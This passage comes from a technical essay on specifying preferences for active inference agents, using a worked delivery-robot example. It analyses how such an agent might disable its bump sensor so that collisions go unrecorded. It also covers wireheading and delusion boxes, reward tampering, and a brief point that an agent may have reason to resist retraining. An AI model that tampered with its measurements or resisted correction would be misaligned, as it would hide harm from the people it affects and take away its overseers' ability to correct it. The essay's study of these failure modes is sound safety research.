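| Observations | The contact signal | Examples of good readings |
| Hidden states | Whether the robot has hit somebody | A world model that contains this state and predicts how the sensors respond to it |
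| Learned internal states | A pattern of activity in a neural network | A way to find out which patterns stand for a bump |
| A reward signal, treated as an observation | A score that arrives with the other readings | A reward function |

Observations ask the least of the designer, who needn't know how the agent represents the world.

### Switching off the bump sensor

Suppose the robot can switch off its contact sensor without losing any time, after which the sensor always reads "no bump". The designer has set $w = 23$ and λ = 1 and defined the preferences over sensor readings. At this weight, a cost minimiser with a working sensor would just take the slow route. The table leaves out the constant $\ln Z$.

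| Plan | Expected cost of the readings | Information gained | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route, sensor off | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fast route, sensor on | 3.30 | 0.325 | 2.97 |
| Slow route, sensor off | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Slow route, sensor on | 3.23 | 0.056 | 3.17 |

The plan with by far the lowest $G$ is to switch off the sensor and take the fast route. The robot then hits somebody on one trip in ten and never records the collision. If it instead picks plans with probability proportional to $e^{-G}$, it still switches off the sensor on about four trips in five.

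Curiosity does oppose the tampering, but too weakly. Turning the sensor off on the fast route gives up 0.325 nats of information and avoids 2.3 nats of expected cost. If a route has bump probability $p$, tampering pays whenever

$$\lambda w \;>\; \frac{\mathrm{H}(p)}{p}$$

where $\mathrm{H}(p)$ is the entropy of the reading. The threshold is about 3.3 on the fast route and 5.6 on the slow one. A yes-or-no reading can never carry more than $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, of information, while there is no limit on how much a bump can cost. So raising the weight, which is how the designer would normally make the robot more careful, gives it a stronger reason to blind itself. With a weight of 30, the dead sensor beats the best honest plan by 2.24 nats instead of 1.97.

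Mazzaglia and colleagues compare an agent whose planning model is biased towards its preferences to a "crooked scientist" who looks for evidence to support a favoured hypothesis. Such an agent might well disable a sensor whose readings conflict with its preferences.

The designer could add a preference against touching the switch. A penalty of more than 1.97 nats would be enough here, but the robot might cover the sensor with tape or wear it out against a wall, and each would need its own penalty. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers the general version of this repair, a reward that depends on the whole history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a suitable reward exists, one given only for following that policy, but a designer who could write out the policy wouldn't usually need a reward.

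### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, described this kind of tampering in its most general form. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and its world and that the agent can program to replace any observation with any other. They asked which agents would use it.

They considered four. A reinforcement-learning agent sets its observed reward to the maximum. A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is a function of its observations, feeds itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores by guessing its next observation correctly, makes the box produce something easy to guess. Only a knowledge-seeking agent has a lasting reason to leave the box alone, because the real world can teach it more than its own invented readings can. (Ring and Orseau call these results statements,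 and support them with arguments that fall short of full proofs.)

In their argument, the reinforcement-learning agent gives probability $P$ to the box existing, and $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Refusing is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, since the reward can't exceed 1. The agent therefore uses the box once $P > 1/(2-\bar r)$, if not sooner. If $\bar r$ is 0.5, this threshold is two thirds, which the agent can reach by exploring.

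An active inference agent has several of these motives at once. Its pragmatic value resembles the goal-seeking agent's score, and its epistemic value gives it some of the knowledge-seeker's reason to keep observing the real world. The ambiguity term favours predictable readings, which makes the agent more like the prediction-seeker. Its response to a delusion box depends on the sizes of these terms, and the delivery robot's preferences are much too strong for epistemic value to outweigh them.

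Some researchers call this kind of tampering wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate their own brains. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes it from other reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a measure that works as designed but captures the goal badly. The tidying robot did this when it pushed toys under the sofa, and the remedy is better specification. Covering its camera would have been wireheading, because the robot would have interfered with the measurement itself. Preventing that requires a design in which the agent can't control the measurement or has no reason to.

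It isn't always clear whether an agent is tampering. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent tampers when it changes the relationship between its readings and the relevant facts beyond the range the designer intended. A robot also changes that relationship when it turns its head, which is acceptable. It is harder to say whether the delivery robot tampers when it passes people with the side its sensors don't cover facing them.

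According to the same paper, an agent has some reason to keep its readings accurate if it also needs them to act. A tidying robot that covers its camera can no longer find the toys. The delivery robot can tamper with its contact sensor and still navigate, because it steers by camera and uses the contact sensor only to count bumps. Designers who add a dedicated sensor for something they care about may therefore create the easiest target for tampering.

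A reward signal is usually dedicated in this way. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the inner reward, $\check r = u(s)$, which depends on the true state $s$, from the observed reward, $r = d_s(\check r)$. The function $d_s$ is harmless as long as it passes the inner reward on unchanged, but an agent that alters its sensor can make it return 1 regardless of the inner reward. Reusing a reward function takes the designer little work, but it leaves the agent with only a single number to falsify instead of a whole scene.

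*AIXIjs* (2017), a set of browser demonstrations of theoretical agents, includes a grid world with a tile that lets the agent replace all its rewards with the largest number available, about $10^{16}$. An active inference agent built like the one by Tschantz and colleagues would avoid this tile, because its preferences form a bell curve around the highest reward that the environment normally offers, and $10^{16}$ is very far from the centre. But matching a distribution protects the agent only from tampering that produces rewards it doesn't prefer, so it would still be drawn to a tile that set the reading exactly to the normal maximum.

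Finding a switch or a tile also takes some ability. Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways, so a preference over readings that looks safe in today's robot may not be safe in a more capable one.

### Preferences over hidden states

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should learn a model of its environment and judge outcomes by what the model implies about the world. For example, when Hibbard's dogs are out of sight, Hibbard uses a mental model to judge that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Someone who cares about the dogs has reason to avoid delusions about them.

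Hibbard then works through a small artificial world with three yes-or-no variables. They follow a fixed cycle, with a 1% chance at each step that the pattern breaks. The agent sees two of the variables and scores a point whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite both readings, but it leaves them alone because it would gain nothing by changing them. The score depends on the third variable as the agent's model represents it, and without real readings the agent would soon lose track of that variable. In a second example, where the agent must predict a variable it can see, an agent that keeps watching scores 0.875 on average and one that overwrites its reading scores 0.5.

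These two examples are not a general proof, and they depend on the agent needing new observations to act well. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world would have no further reason to observe it.

For the delivery robot, the designer can attach the same costs to the state "the robot has hit somebody". Switching off the sensor doesn't change the chance of that state, so the 2.3 nats that the robot saved by tampering are no longer available. Whether it keeps the sensor on is a separate matter, and here the choice of formula comes in again. Suppose the sensor, when on, detects 90% of bumps and gives a false alarm on 5% of trips without one. On the fast route, with $w = 23$, the scores are:

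| Preferences over | Formula | Sensor on | Sensor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | Expected cost minus information gain | 3.92 | 1.00 |
| States | Risk over states plus ambiguity | 3.19 | 2.97 |
| States | Expected cost minus information gain | 3.12 | 3.30 |

With risk over states plus ambiguity, the robot still turns the sensor off. Doing so doesn't improve its score on bumps, but a working sensor makes mistakes, which the formula counts as 0.21 nats of ambiguity, while a dead sensor is perfectly predictable. The robot would still choose its route by its real chance of hitting somebody, so with a weight of 30 it would go slowly, but the designer would have no record of any bumps. Subtracting the information gain about hidden states makes the robot keep the sensor on, by a margin of 0.18 nats. The two formulas are equivalent for preferences over readings but not for preferences over states.

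In *The Explosion Afraid of Itself*, Buteau (2026) claims instead that ambiguity discourages an active inference agent from altering its own perception, because the agent can't easily predict how its changed senses would respond. This seems plausible for a robot that considers installing an unfamiliar camera. The claim fails for a switch that makes a sensor always give the same reading, because that reading is easy to predict.

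A better way to protect the sensor is to let the robot act on its readings. In Hibbard's examples the agent's next action depends on what it sees, but the delivery robot learns about a bump too late to change anything on that trip. If it could stop and call for help, and this cut the penalty for a bump from 23 to 11.5 nats without adding any delay, a sensor that caught every bump would save 1.15 nats per fast trip, several times the ambiguity that made the sensor worth switching off.

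All of this requires the model to represent bumps correctly. If the robot learned its model while the sensor was always on and always right, the data never separated a bump from a contact signal, and the model may use one variable for both. Switching off the sensor then seems to prevent bumps, and the score for the fast route falls back to 1.00. (Inaccurate models also cause simpler disasters: *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* imagines somebody who takes a pistol for a hair dryer.)

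### When the agent learns its own states

Few designers can list the hidden states of a complicated environment by hand, so the agent usually learns them. Mazzaglia and colleagues stress that an agent's internal states needn't correspond one to one with states of the world, because they serve to explain what the agent senses. Two agents in the same building could learn different states. The learned states may contain no single pattern that means "the robot has hit somebody", and if one exists, the designer has to find it.

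Hibbard proposes writing the goal as a specification, such as a description or a set of pictures, which the agent later matches against its learned model. For example, given the specification "John Smith is healthy", the agent would have to find John Smith in its model and then find his health. Hibbard acknowledges that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. A specification that matches the wrong thing seems more dangerous, because the agent would then act on that match.

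Engineers can also infer the preferred states from examples of good observations, an approach Mazzaglia and colleagues report for both simulated and real robots. But anything the network maps to the preferred state will count as success, so if the preferred state is an empty corridor, a photograph of one might also count.

Retraining can also change what an agent's preferences refer to. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a model that represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1). After an update, the model may represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the preferences refer to positions in the list, the agent would then pursue the opposite goal, even though nothing in the world has changed.

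An agent that foresees this may have a reason to stop anyone from retraining it. The paper shows that this reason disappears if the agent plans as though its current model will choose all its future actions. Even then, a reward that depends on the agent's beliefs works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs accurately and the observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done. The paper also acknowledges that preventing tampering does not solve the problem of specifying a good reward.

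### Why agents don't settle for imagined success

A forum post, *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking*, raises the same worry about active inference as a theory of living things, because an organism has access only to its own internal states. In the post's example, an agent wants the world to be full of paperclips and represents this goal as observing a world full of paperclips. The agent could connect its sensors to a simple simulator and observe an endless supply of fictional paperclips. The question is what stops it from doing so.

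One answer is that evolution has given organisms good priors, because animals whose preferences led them to fool themselves died out. The post's author finds this incomplete, because people are unsure what they want, while active inference models usually keep preferences over observations fixed. They are fixed because an agent whose preferences changed with experience would drift towards preferring whatever tends to happen to it. The author suggests that conflicting preferences might give some protection against self-deception. For example, Alice wants to feel successful, so she avoids applying to a prestigious university that may reject her. But she also wants her friend to think she is successful, feels guilty about not trying, and applies. Together the two preferences bring her closer to real success, even though neither is about it.

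A commenter replied that active inference fixes only the deepest preferences, such as those for body temperature, and lets the shallower ones change. Another guessed that most people fool themselves quite a bit, and that when they don't, it is because they care about "doing the real thing". The author agreed that people fool themselves all the time, but said the puzzle is why they don't fool themselves to death.

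The evolutionary answer explains why animals with fatal delusions are rare, but it doesn't help an engineer much. An animal that falsified its sense of temperature would freeze. The delivery robot has a fixed preference for a clean reading, but it comes to no harm when it stops recording bumps. Conflicting preferences would help if the robot had to get its preferred readings from two sensors that it couldn't fool in the same way, such as a contact sensor on its body and a camera on the corridor ceiling. But that is an ordinary engineering precaution, and a robot that could reach both sensors would defeat it. The post offers no experiment or formal model, though its author hopes to develop one.

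Defining preferences over hidden states comes closest to Hibbard's proposal. An agent with such preferences values the corridor itself rather than the readings of it, as long as its model distinguishes the two.

### What a noisy sensor rules out

A designer who stays with preferences over readings also faces a mathematical limit. If the preferences link states and readings in the same way as the world model does, as Champion and colleagues assume, the preferred readings must be those that some mixture of preferred states would produce.

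Take the contact sensor with 90% detection and 5% false alarms, and let $x$ be the preferred probability that the robot has hit somebody. The preferred probability of a bump reading is

$$0.90\,x + 0.05\,(1-x) \;=\; 0.05 + 0.85\,x$$

Since $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the probability of a bump reading can't go below 5% or above 90%. Even a robot certain that it will hit nobody expects a bump reading on one trip in twenty. But at $w = 23$, the designer gave a bump reading a preferred probability of about one in ten billion. That would require $x$ to be about −0.059, which is impossible because $x$ is a probability.

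Champion and colleagues use a simpler sensor, which is right 60% of the time in each of two states. If a designer sets the preferred probabilities of the two readings to 0.8 and 0.2, the states would need probabilities of 2 and −1 to produce them.

This restricts the weights a designer can use. For any pair of preferences compatible with the contact sensor, a bump reading can be at most 19 times less probable than a clean one, so at λ = 1 the penalty for a bump reading is at most $\ln 19$, equivalent to 2.94 minutes of delay. Choosing the slow route requires a weight above 22. A weight of 23 would be compatible only if the sensor gave fewer than one false alarm in about ten billion clean trips.

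Deriving the preferred readings from the preferred states makes the two consistent, but it doesn't make the robot careful. Even if the designer treats hitting somebody as infinitely bad, so that $x$ is zero, the preferred readings are still 5% bumps and 95% clean because of false alarms. The fast route then scores 1.26 with the sensor on and 1.05 with it off, and the slow route scores 3.20 with the sensor on. The robot takes the fast route with the sensor off, because the false alarms have made bump readings acceptable.

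In practice, a programmer can ignore the limit. The formula that subtracts information gain from expected cost works with any preferences over readings, and so does its equivalent, risk over readings plus ambiguity. Champion and colleagues describe a dilemma in which one must either pick preferences that fit the sensor or give up the theoretical connection between the four versions of expected free energy.

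The limit matters more for the claim that one model holds everything. Champion and colleagues point out that active inference papers often use the same symbol, $P(o)$, for the preferences and for the model's prediction of its readings. The states and the sensor already determine the prediction, so if the preferences and the prediction really are the same distribution, a designer can't freely choose the preferred readings.

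### Outcomes that nobody listed

So far, the designer has known which outcomes to care about. Ring and Orseau mention a robot whose designers want it to explore, so they reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot soon discovers that turning in circles is the best way to earn this reward, because the designers forgot to specify that it should get somewhere.

The delivery robot has the same gap, because its costs cover time and bumps but not whether the parcel arrives. A robot that puts the parcel down at the start and declares the trip over takes 0 minutes and bumps nobody, so its cost is 0. If the designer wrote the preferences as a formula, $e^{-\lambda C}$ also applies to this outcome and gives it the highest probability.

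If the designer typed in the preferences as a table of the four expected outcomes, a 0-minute trip isn't in it. Its preferred probability is zero and its penalty is infinite, so the robot delivers the parcel. This is luck, because the table can exclude good outcomes too. If somebody opens a completely safe new corridor that takes 2 minutes, the robot won't use it, because that outcome isn't listed either. A program can't take the logarithm of zero, so a programmer may substitute a tiny number. With a floor of $10^{-16}$, chosen for numerical reasons, an unlisted outcome has a penalty of about 37 nats.

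Leaving out a whole variable has a different effect. Suppose a vase stands in the corridor. If the robot's model doesn't include the vase, the robot is indifferent to it, as a cost minimiser would be. But the model may well include the vase, since the robot has to steer around things. A designer with no view about the vase might then give "intact" and "broken" a preferred probability of 0.5 each, which looks neutral.

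Giving equal probability to the vase breaking and staying intact isn't neutral for an agent that matches distributions. A plan that is certain to leave the vase intact adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, of risk, while a plan that breaks it half the time adds none. At λ = 1, the robot would accept up to 42 seconds of delay to raise the vase's chance of breaking from zero to one half. A cost function with no term for vases would never produce this behaviour, so here converting costs to probabilities has made an omission worse.

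One possible repair is to fill in the missing preferences from the robot's own forecast of what would happen if it stood still, so the designer doesn't have to anticipate every object it might break. If the vase would survive with probability 0.999, a plan with a 10% chance of breaking it adds about 0.37 nats of risk, and a plan that avoids it adds none. But the robot would also prefer to leave a spill on the floor, because the spill would stay there if it stood still. And a preference of this strength would still let the robot risk the vase to save half a minute.

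## Setting how strong and how sharp the preferences are

After choosing which outcomes the preferences cover and how bad each one is compared with the others, the designer still has to set λ, which determines how much the goals count relative to gaining information.

Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, writes this trade-off out. (A POMDP is the standard mathematical model of an agent that can't see its state directly.) Suppose the preferred log-probability of each observation is λ times its reward, up to a constant. Dividing an agent's whole score by λ doesn't change how it ranks plans, and leaves

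$$\text{expected reward} \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\times\text{information gain}$$

The second term hardly matters when λ is large, but if λ is too small, the agent may be "distracted", in Wei's word, and neglect its task to collect information.

The delivery robot expects 0.269 nats more information from the fast route than from the slow one. Dividing by λ turns this into minutes, so the slow route has the better score only if

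$$0.09\,w \;>\; 2 + \frac{0.269}{\lambda}$$

| Preference strength λ | Minutes credited to the fast route for information | Bump weight at which the slow route wins |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost only | 0 | 22.2 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 25.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.69 | 52.1 |

A bump weight of 23 therefore works as a cost but not as a preference at λ = 1. The designer would have to raise λ above about 3.8 or the weight above 25.2 to fix this.

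Many implementations have another multiplier, γ, which scales the whole expected free energy before the agent turns it into probabilities. γ is easy to confuse with λ, but it only controls how random the choice is. With a weight of 23 and λ = 1, the robot wrongly takes the fast route on 55% of trips when γ is 1 and on 88% when γ is 10.

Raising λ has a drawback if the preferences are over sensor readings. At a weight of 23, the robot gains by switching off its contact sensor on the fast route whenever λ is above 0.14, but it prefers the slow route only when λ is above 3.8. No value of λ both removes the incentive to switch off the sensor and makes the robot prefer the slow route, so the designer would have to change what the preferences are about.

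### What the information term makes up for

Wei also asks how much reward an agent loses by minimising expected free energy, compared with a Bayes-optimal agent, which plans to act on what it will learn from later observations. Wei's baseline is an agent that fixes its actions in advance, like the standard active inference planner, but has no information term. Wei's main claim is that the information term recovers some of the reward an agent loses by fixing its actions in advance.

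The delivery robot's third route, through the junction, is a case where this works. With the correct weight of 30, the slow route has a loss of 3.3. The junction route has a loss of 4 if the robot must choose its corridor in advance, but only 2 if it looks first. Seeing which corridor is crowded gives $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, of information. At λ = 0.5 this counts as 1.39 minutes, which lowers the junction route's score from 4 to 2.61. The slow route gets a small credit for information too and scores 3.19. The robot therefore goes to the junction, sees which corridor is empty, replans and finishes with a loss of 2.

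But suppose that both corridors always cost 4, and the robot can only learn at the junction which one somebody has repainted. If its model includes the colour of the walls, learning this is also worth 0.693 nats, and at λ = 0.5 the robot still makes the trip. It ignores the paint once λ is above about 0.91, but then it also skips the trip when a corridor might be crowded and the trip would be useful. This happens because information gain measures how much the robot would learn, regardless of how much time the knowledge would save.

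Wei's theorem gives an upper limit on how much reward each agent loses compared with the Bayes-optimal agent. For the baseline agent, the part of the limit that comes from information grows with the square of the planning horizon. The active inference agent has the same limit minus a term that grows in proportion to the horizon. Wei describes this as a linear improvement, but it is relatively small when the horizon is long. With a horizon of about 100 steps and rewards of at most 1, the subtracted term removes about 1% of the part that comes from information. Comparing the two limits also doesn't show which agent would do better on a particular task.

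The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent already knows how its world works (Wei bounds the loss from a wrong model separately) and mostly visits situations that the optimal agent would also visit. It also assumes preferences strong enough that, along the optimal agent's path, each observation increases expected reward by at least as much as it reduces the information still to be gained. A designer seldom knows that path beforehand, and Wei advises making the differences in reward large.

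Wei also assumes that the active inference agent's choices are on average at least as close to optimal as the baseline's, which nearly assumes the conclusion. Finally, the theorem requires every step to yield at least 2 nats of information, enough to single out one of about seven equally likely possibilities. Wei calls these last two assumptions conservative. A yes-or-no bump reading yields at most 0.693 nats, so the theorem doesn't cover the delivery robot.

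This justification for the information term no longer holds with a better planner. Sophisticated inference, the recursive scheme that Da Costa and colleagues analysed, already gives the junction route its true cost of 2. It then adds the information gain on top, and Wei notes that it can no longer count as an approximation to optimal planning. Even with the better planner, the robot might still go to look at the paint.

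Wei mentions a related objective called active sensing, which rewards an agent for how certain it will be after the next observation instead of how much its beliefs will change. A robot that already knew which corridor was crowded would get full credit under active sensing but none for information gain. Under expected free energy, an agent can score better when it knows less, because it has more left to learn. Wei suggests active sensing may distract an agent less from its rewards.

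### When the agent is still learning how the world works

Wei's agent knows its world, and the advice for it is to keep λ high enough. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) study an agent that must learn the effects of its actions while pursuing a reward. They point out that the core theory doesn't specify the exchange rate between nats and reward, and prove that no constant rate is right for such an agent.

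Regret measures performance as the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the best policy from the start. A good learning algorithm's regret grows roughly with the square root of time, so its average loss per attempt falls towards zero. For active inference with a fixed λ, regret can grow in proportion to time, so the average loss may never approach zero. Part of this loss comes from choosing at random, since a fixed λ leaves every action, including the bad ones, with some minimum probability.

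Another part comes from uncertainty that experience can't reduce. The delivery robot gets 0.325 nats on the fast route because it can't predict whether a given trip will end in a bump, even if it knows the chance is 10%. The thousandth trip is as unpredictable as the first, and the robot learns nothing from it that it can use later, yet the formula adds 0.325 nats each time. At a weight of 23 and λ = 1, the robot therefore keeps preferring the worse route indefinitely. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this term alone can cause regret that grows in proportion to time, even in an agent that knows the true dynamics and rewards.

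Expected information about lasting facts has the opposite problem, because it falls too quickly. Over $n$ tries of an action, the expected information about its effects shrinks roughly as $1/n$, while the error in the agent's estimate shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. After 100 tries, the information has fallen to about a hundredth and the error only to a tenth. An agent that got unlucky results from the best action early on may therefore expect to learn too little from it to try it again. Kandemir and Çelikok built a four-state environment in which an agent that always takes its top-scoring action permanently abandons the best action with probability at least 1/24.

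Suppose there is a 10% chance that the delivery robot's fast corridor has become quiet, so that only 1% of trips through it now end in a bump. With a weight of 30, the expected loss is 3.73 for the fast route and 3.3 for the slow one. Thirty trial trips would lose about 21 minutes if the corridor has not become quiet, while a quiet corridor would save 2 minutes on every later trip. But one trial yields less than 0.007 nats about whether the corridor is quiet. That outweighs the fast route's extra loss only if λ is below 0.016, and at that setting the robot would also accept almost any loss for an unpredictable trip. Raising λ stops the robot from seeking out accidents but makes it even less likely to check the corridor.

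To fix this, they drop the term for unpredictable outcomes, take the square root of the information about lasting facts, and multiply it by the range of rewards. The exchange rate between information and reward then adjusts automatically as data accumulate. This version's regret grows with the square root of time, provided the agent's description of its states omits nothing relevant. For a fixed reward, the guarantee they prove is no better than the one for simple visit counts, but the method has an advantage over some rivals when the goals keep changing in response to the agent's data.

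In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) examine the danger of too little curiosity. They multiply the information gain by a coefficient β, which plays the same role as 1/λ, and subtract the agent's estimate of how far an outcome will fall short of the ideal. They call β sufficient if, for at least one available action, the weighted information gain is as large as the expected shortfall. They prove that, under this condition and some others, the agent's beliefs converge to the truth and its cumulative regret stays below a stated bound.

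They tested a range of β values in simulations. In one task, an agent monitored a chemical plume with sensors that stop working properly above a certain concentration. The agent needed a larger β when the readings gave little information about the unknown quantity, but too large a β made its estimates worse. They recommend starting with a moderate value, raising it only if the information term stays small, and stopping when the estimation error no longer falls. This is easier to do in a simulator, where the error is known, than on a working robot.

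The regret bound by Li and colleagues also contains a term for the goal, which adds, at every step, the largest possible gap between the true shortfall and the agent's estimate of it. In a simulated power grid with 40 settings, a constant bias in the estimate made regret grow roughly linearly. Tuning curiosity can help an agent learn about its world, but it doesn't correct a mistake in the goal its designer gave it.

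A companion paper, *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026), replaces the fixed coefficient λ with a schedule. One part estimates how much curiosity is needed to give information a weight comparable to that of the expected shortfall, and the other reduces curiosity to zero as the agent's beliefs approach a target level of certainty. The designer no longer has to guess λ, but someone still has to choose the target.

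### Soft, hard and staged goals

So far λ has scaled a whole set of costs. A designer who writes the preferences directly also decides whether to put nearly all the probability on one outcome and whether to prefer different outcomes at different moments. Torresan and colleagues tested both decisions on a 3×3 grid with no obstacles. The agent starts in the top left corner and has four moves to reach the bottom right. It always knows which tile it's on but has to learn what its moves do.

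Four moves, each in one of four directions, make 256 possible plans. Only the six with two moves down and two to the right work. The agents also have no record of their past actions and have to infer them, as *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) describes.

Hard preferences put almost all the probability on a single tile, and soft ones spread it according to distance from that tile. With staged preferences, the preferred tile changes at each step along a path to the corner, while unstaged preferences use the final goal at every step. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents with each combination for 200 episodes.

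| Preferences | How the agents did |
|---|---|
| Hard, staged | All ten reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, staged | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 |
| Soft, unstaged | A sharp slump around episode 50, then at least 60% of agents succeeding in most episodes |
| Hard, unstaged | A shallower slump, but slightly fewer successes overall |

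The agents with unstaged goals spent 15% of their time on the goal tile when the goals were soft and 14.2% when they were hard. An agent can reach the tile only at the last of an episode's five time steps, so the maximum is 20%, and these figures would correspond to success in about 75% and 71% of episodes. With ten agents of each kind, the difference is too small to conclude much about whether soft goals are better.

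### Why unfamiliar plans scored well

The slump is the most interesting result because it came after the agents had been improving. Torresan and colleagues found that unstaged agents came to give some failing plans a better expected free energy than the plans that worked. The agents had rarely tried these failing plans, so they were unsure where they led.

This happens because an uncertain prediction can have a lower risk than a confident prediction of a wrong outcome. Suppose three possible outcomes have preferences of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. If the agent knows a plan will end in one of the two wrong outcomes, the plan's risk is $-\ln 0.01$, or 4.61 nats. If the agent knows nothing about where a plan will end and gives each outcome a probability of one third, the risk is only 1.98 nats, because the spread-out prediction is closer to the preferences.

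A plan known to reach the right outcome still has the lowest risk, at 0.02. But an unstaged agent compares every step of a plan with the final goal, and even a perfect route is on other tiles for three of its four steps. In the next table, the goal tile has a preference of 0.98 and the other eight tiles share the rest equally. The scores are totals over four moves, and an unfamiliar plan is assumed to be equally likely to lead to any tile at each step. The staged path runs along the top edge and then down.

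| Plan | Expected cost, unstaged | Risk, unstaged | Risk, staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, along the staged path | 17.99 | 17.99 | 0.08 |
| Familiar, reaches the goal by the opposite corner | 17.99 | 17.99 | 17.99 |
| Familiar, never on a preferred tile | 23.97 | 23.97 | 23.97 |
| Unfamiliar | 21.31 | 12.52 | 12.52 |

(Figures in nats; lower is better.)

An agent that minimised expected cost would take a familiar route to the goal. Risk is expected cost minus the entropy of the agent's predictions, and here the entropy term lowers the risk of the unfamiliar plan by $\ln 9$, or 2.20 nats, per step. An agent with the right goal therefore ranks a plan it knows nothing about well ahead of one it knows will succeed.

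Two other parts of the design limited the damage. The agents combined expected free energy with a term for how well each plan fitted their observations and beliefs, which penalized unfamiliar plans. They also chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that began with it and taking the move with the highest total, rather than following the single most probable plan. Since all six working plans consist of moves down and to the right, one of those moves usually had the highest total even when a failing plan ranked first, and the agents failed when another move did.

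Trying an unfamiliar plan makes it familiar, and for some agents the failing plans lost probability again from about episode 160. Torresan and colleagues describe the tendency to try unfamiliar plans as an extra drive to explore, hidden in the term meant to represent the goal. A designer who removed the information terms to get a purely goal-directed agent would therefore still get one that explores.

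They suggest softer goals as a way to limit the problem, but much harder goals should also work. In the table's example, the familiar route scores better than the unfamiliar plan once the penalty for a wrong tile exceeds 15.8 nats, which means giving that tile a preferred probability below about 0.00000014. This agrees with Da Costa and colleagues' result that a large enough λ outweighs the entropy. A preference of 0.98 is fairly weak on this scale, even though it looks hard.

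### What staging costs

Staging solves the problem because the familiar route now matches the preferences at every step. But to write the stages, the designer must already know a good route. Torresan and colleagues compare staging to reward shaping, and say that specifying a whole path may not be feasible in more complex environments. For the delivery robot, the designer would have to write down where the robot should be at each moment of the slow route.

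The staged agents with hard goals also learned less about what their moves do, because they kept repeating one route. The unstaged agents eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues think knowing them all might help if a path were blocked, though they didn't test this. The second row of the table gives a reason to agree, since an agent with hard staged goals rates the opposite way round much worse than a plan it knows nothing about.

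Delays could cause similar trouble. If something holds the agent up for one move, it can no longer be on the preferred tile at the preferred time, because it would have to cover two tiles in one move to catch up. Hard preferences treat every other tile as equally bad, so following the path one step late scores no better than wandering off. Soft staged preferences would still favour tiles near the right one. The hard version did best in a world where nothing went wrong, so it may not do best in a place like a busy office corridor, where delays are common.

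### Wanting an outcome more or trusting a signal more

An agent may neglect something important because its preference is too weak or because its information is unreliable. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities in a simulated animal, where interoception means sensing one's own body. The animal lives on a 6×6 grid with one food tile and one water tile. It dies if hunger, thirst or lack of oxygen reaches a limit, and it has to go under water to drink, which uses up oxygen.

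One version of the agent changes its sensory precision, which here means the probability that a bodily signal reports the right level. Precision is normally 0.65 for each need. When one need becomes the most urgent, its precision rises to 0.9 and that of the other two falls to 0.525. Another version changes the preferences instead, so water becomes more desirable as thirst grows and food as hunger grows.

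On 11 layouts of the grid, the unmodified agent survived for 56% of an episode on average. Changing precision raised this to 83%, changing preferences to 67%, and changing both to 94%. The effect of changing preferences alone was uncertain, and its true value could have been zero or slightly negative.

On these layouts, stronger preferences seemed to help mainly where survival was difficult. Grimbly and colleagues tested this on 72 new layouts, with the analysis fixed in advance, and didn't confirm it. Changing the preferences made almost no difference on the 24 hardest layouts and helped most on the easiest. Averaged over all 72, each change improved survival, and the two together improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

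Preferences affected learning indirectly, as they did in the 3×3 grid. The agent learned how its bodily signals relate to its needs, and the learning rule did not use its preferences. But agents with changing preferences kept their needs within a narrower range, so they learned little about the levels they rarely reached. They learned slightly better than the unmodified agent about the levels they did reach.

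The comparison isn't perfectly even. Changing precision altered both the signal and the agent's beliefs about its reliability. The agent could also direct precision towards oxygen but had no oxygen preference to adjust. On six of the layouts, Grimbly and colleagues altered only the beliefs and still found a large improvement, so better signals can't fully explain the improvement.

They warn that survival alone doesn't reveal which mechanism an agent uses, and a designer who tunes preferences by watching behaviour faces the same difficulty. Suppose the delivery robot has the correct weight of 30 but wrongly treats half of its contact signals as false alarms. Leaving information aside, it then takes the fast route, just as it did when the sensor missed half of all bumps, and a weight above 44.4 would again make it take the slow one. If the designer raised the weight that far and somebody later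 corrected the robot's beliefs about its sensor, the robot would accept a delay of at least 4 minutes to avoid the fast route's extra bumps, although the designer thought avoiding them was worth at most 2.7 minutes.

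## Building the world model that the preferences rely on

A robot with the preferences its designer intended can still take the wrong route if it mispredicts what will happen. Suppose the delivery robot gives bumps the correct weight of 30 but estimates the chance of a bump on the fast route at 2%, when it is really 10%. It calculates an expected penalty of 1 + 0.02 × 30, or 1.6, for the fast route and 3.3 for the slow one. It therefore takes the fast route, where the true expected penalty is 4.0.

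| Robot | Weight on a bump | Believed chance of a bump, fast route | Cost it expects, fast / slow | Takes | True cost at a weight of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 10 | 10% | 2.0 / 3.1 | fast | 4.0 |
| Wrong prediction | 30 | 2% | 1.6 / 3.3 | fast | 4.0 |
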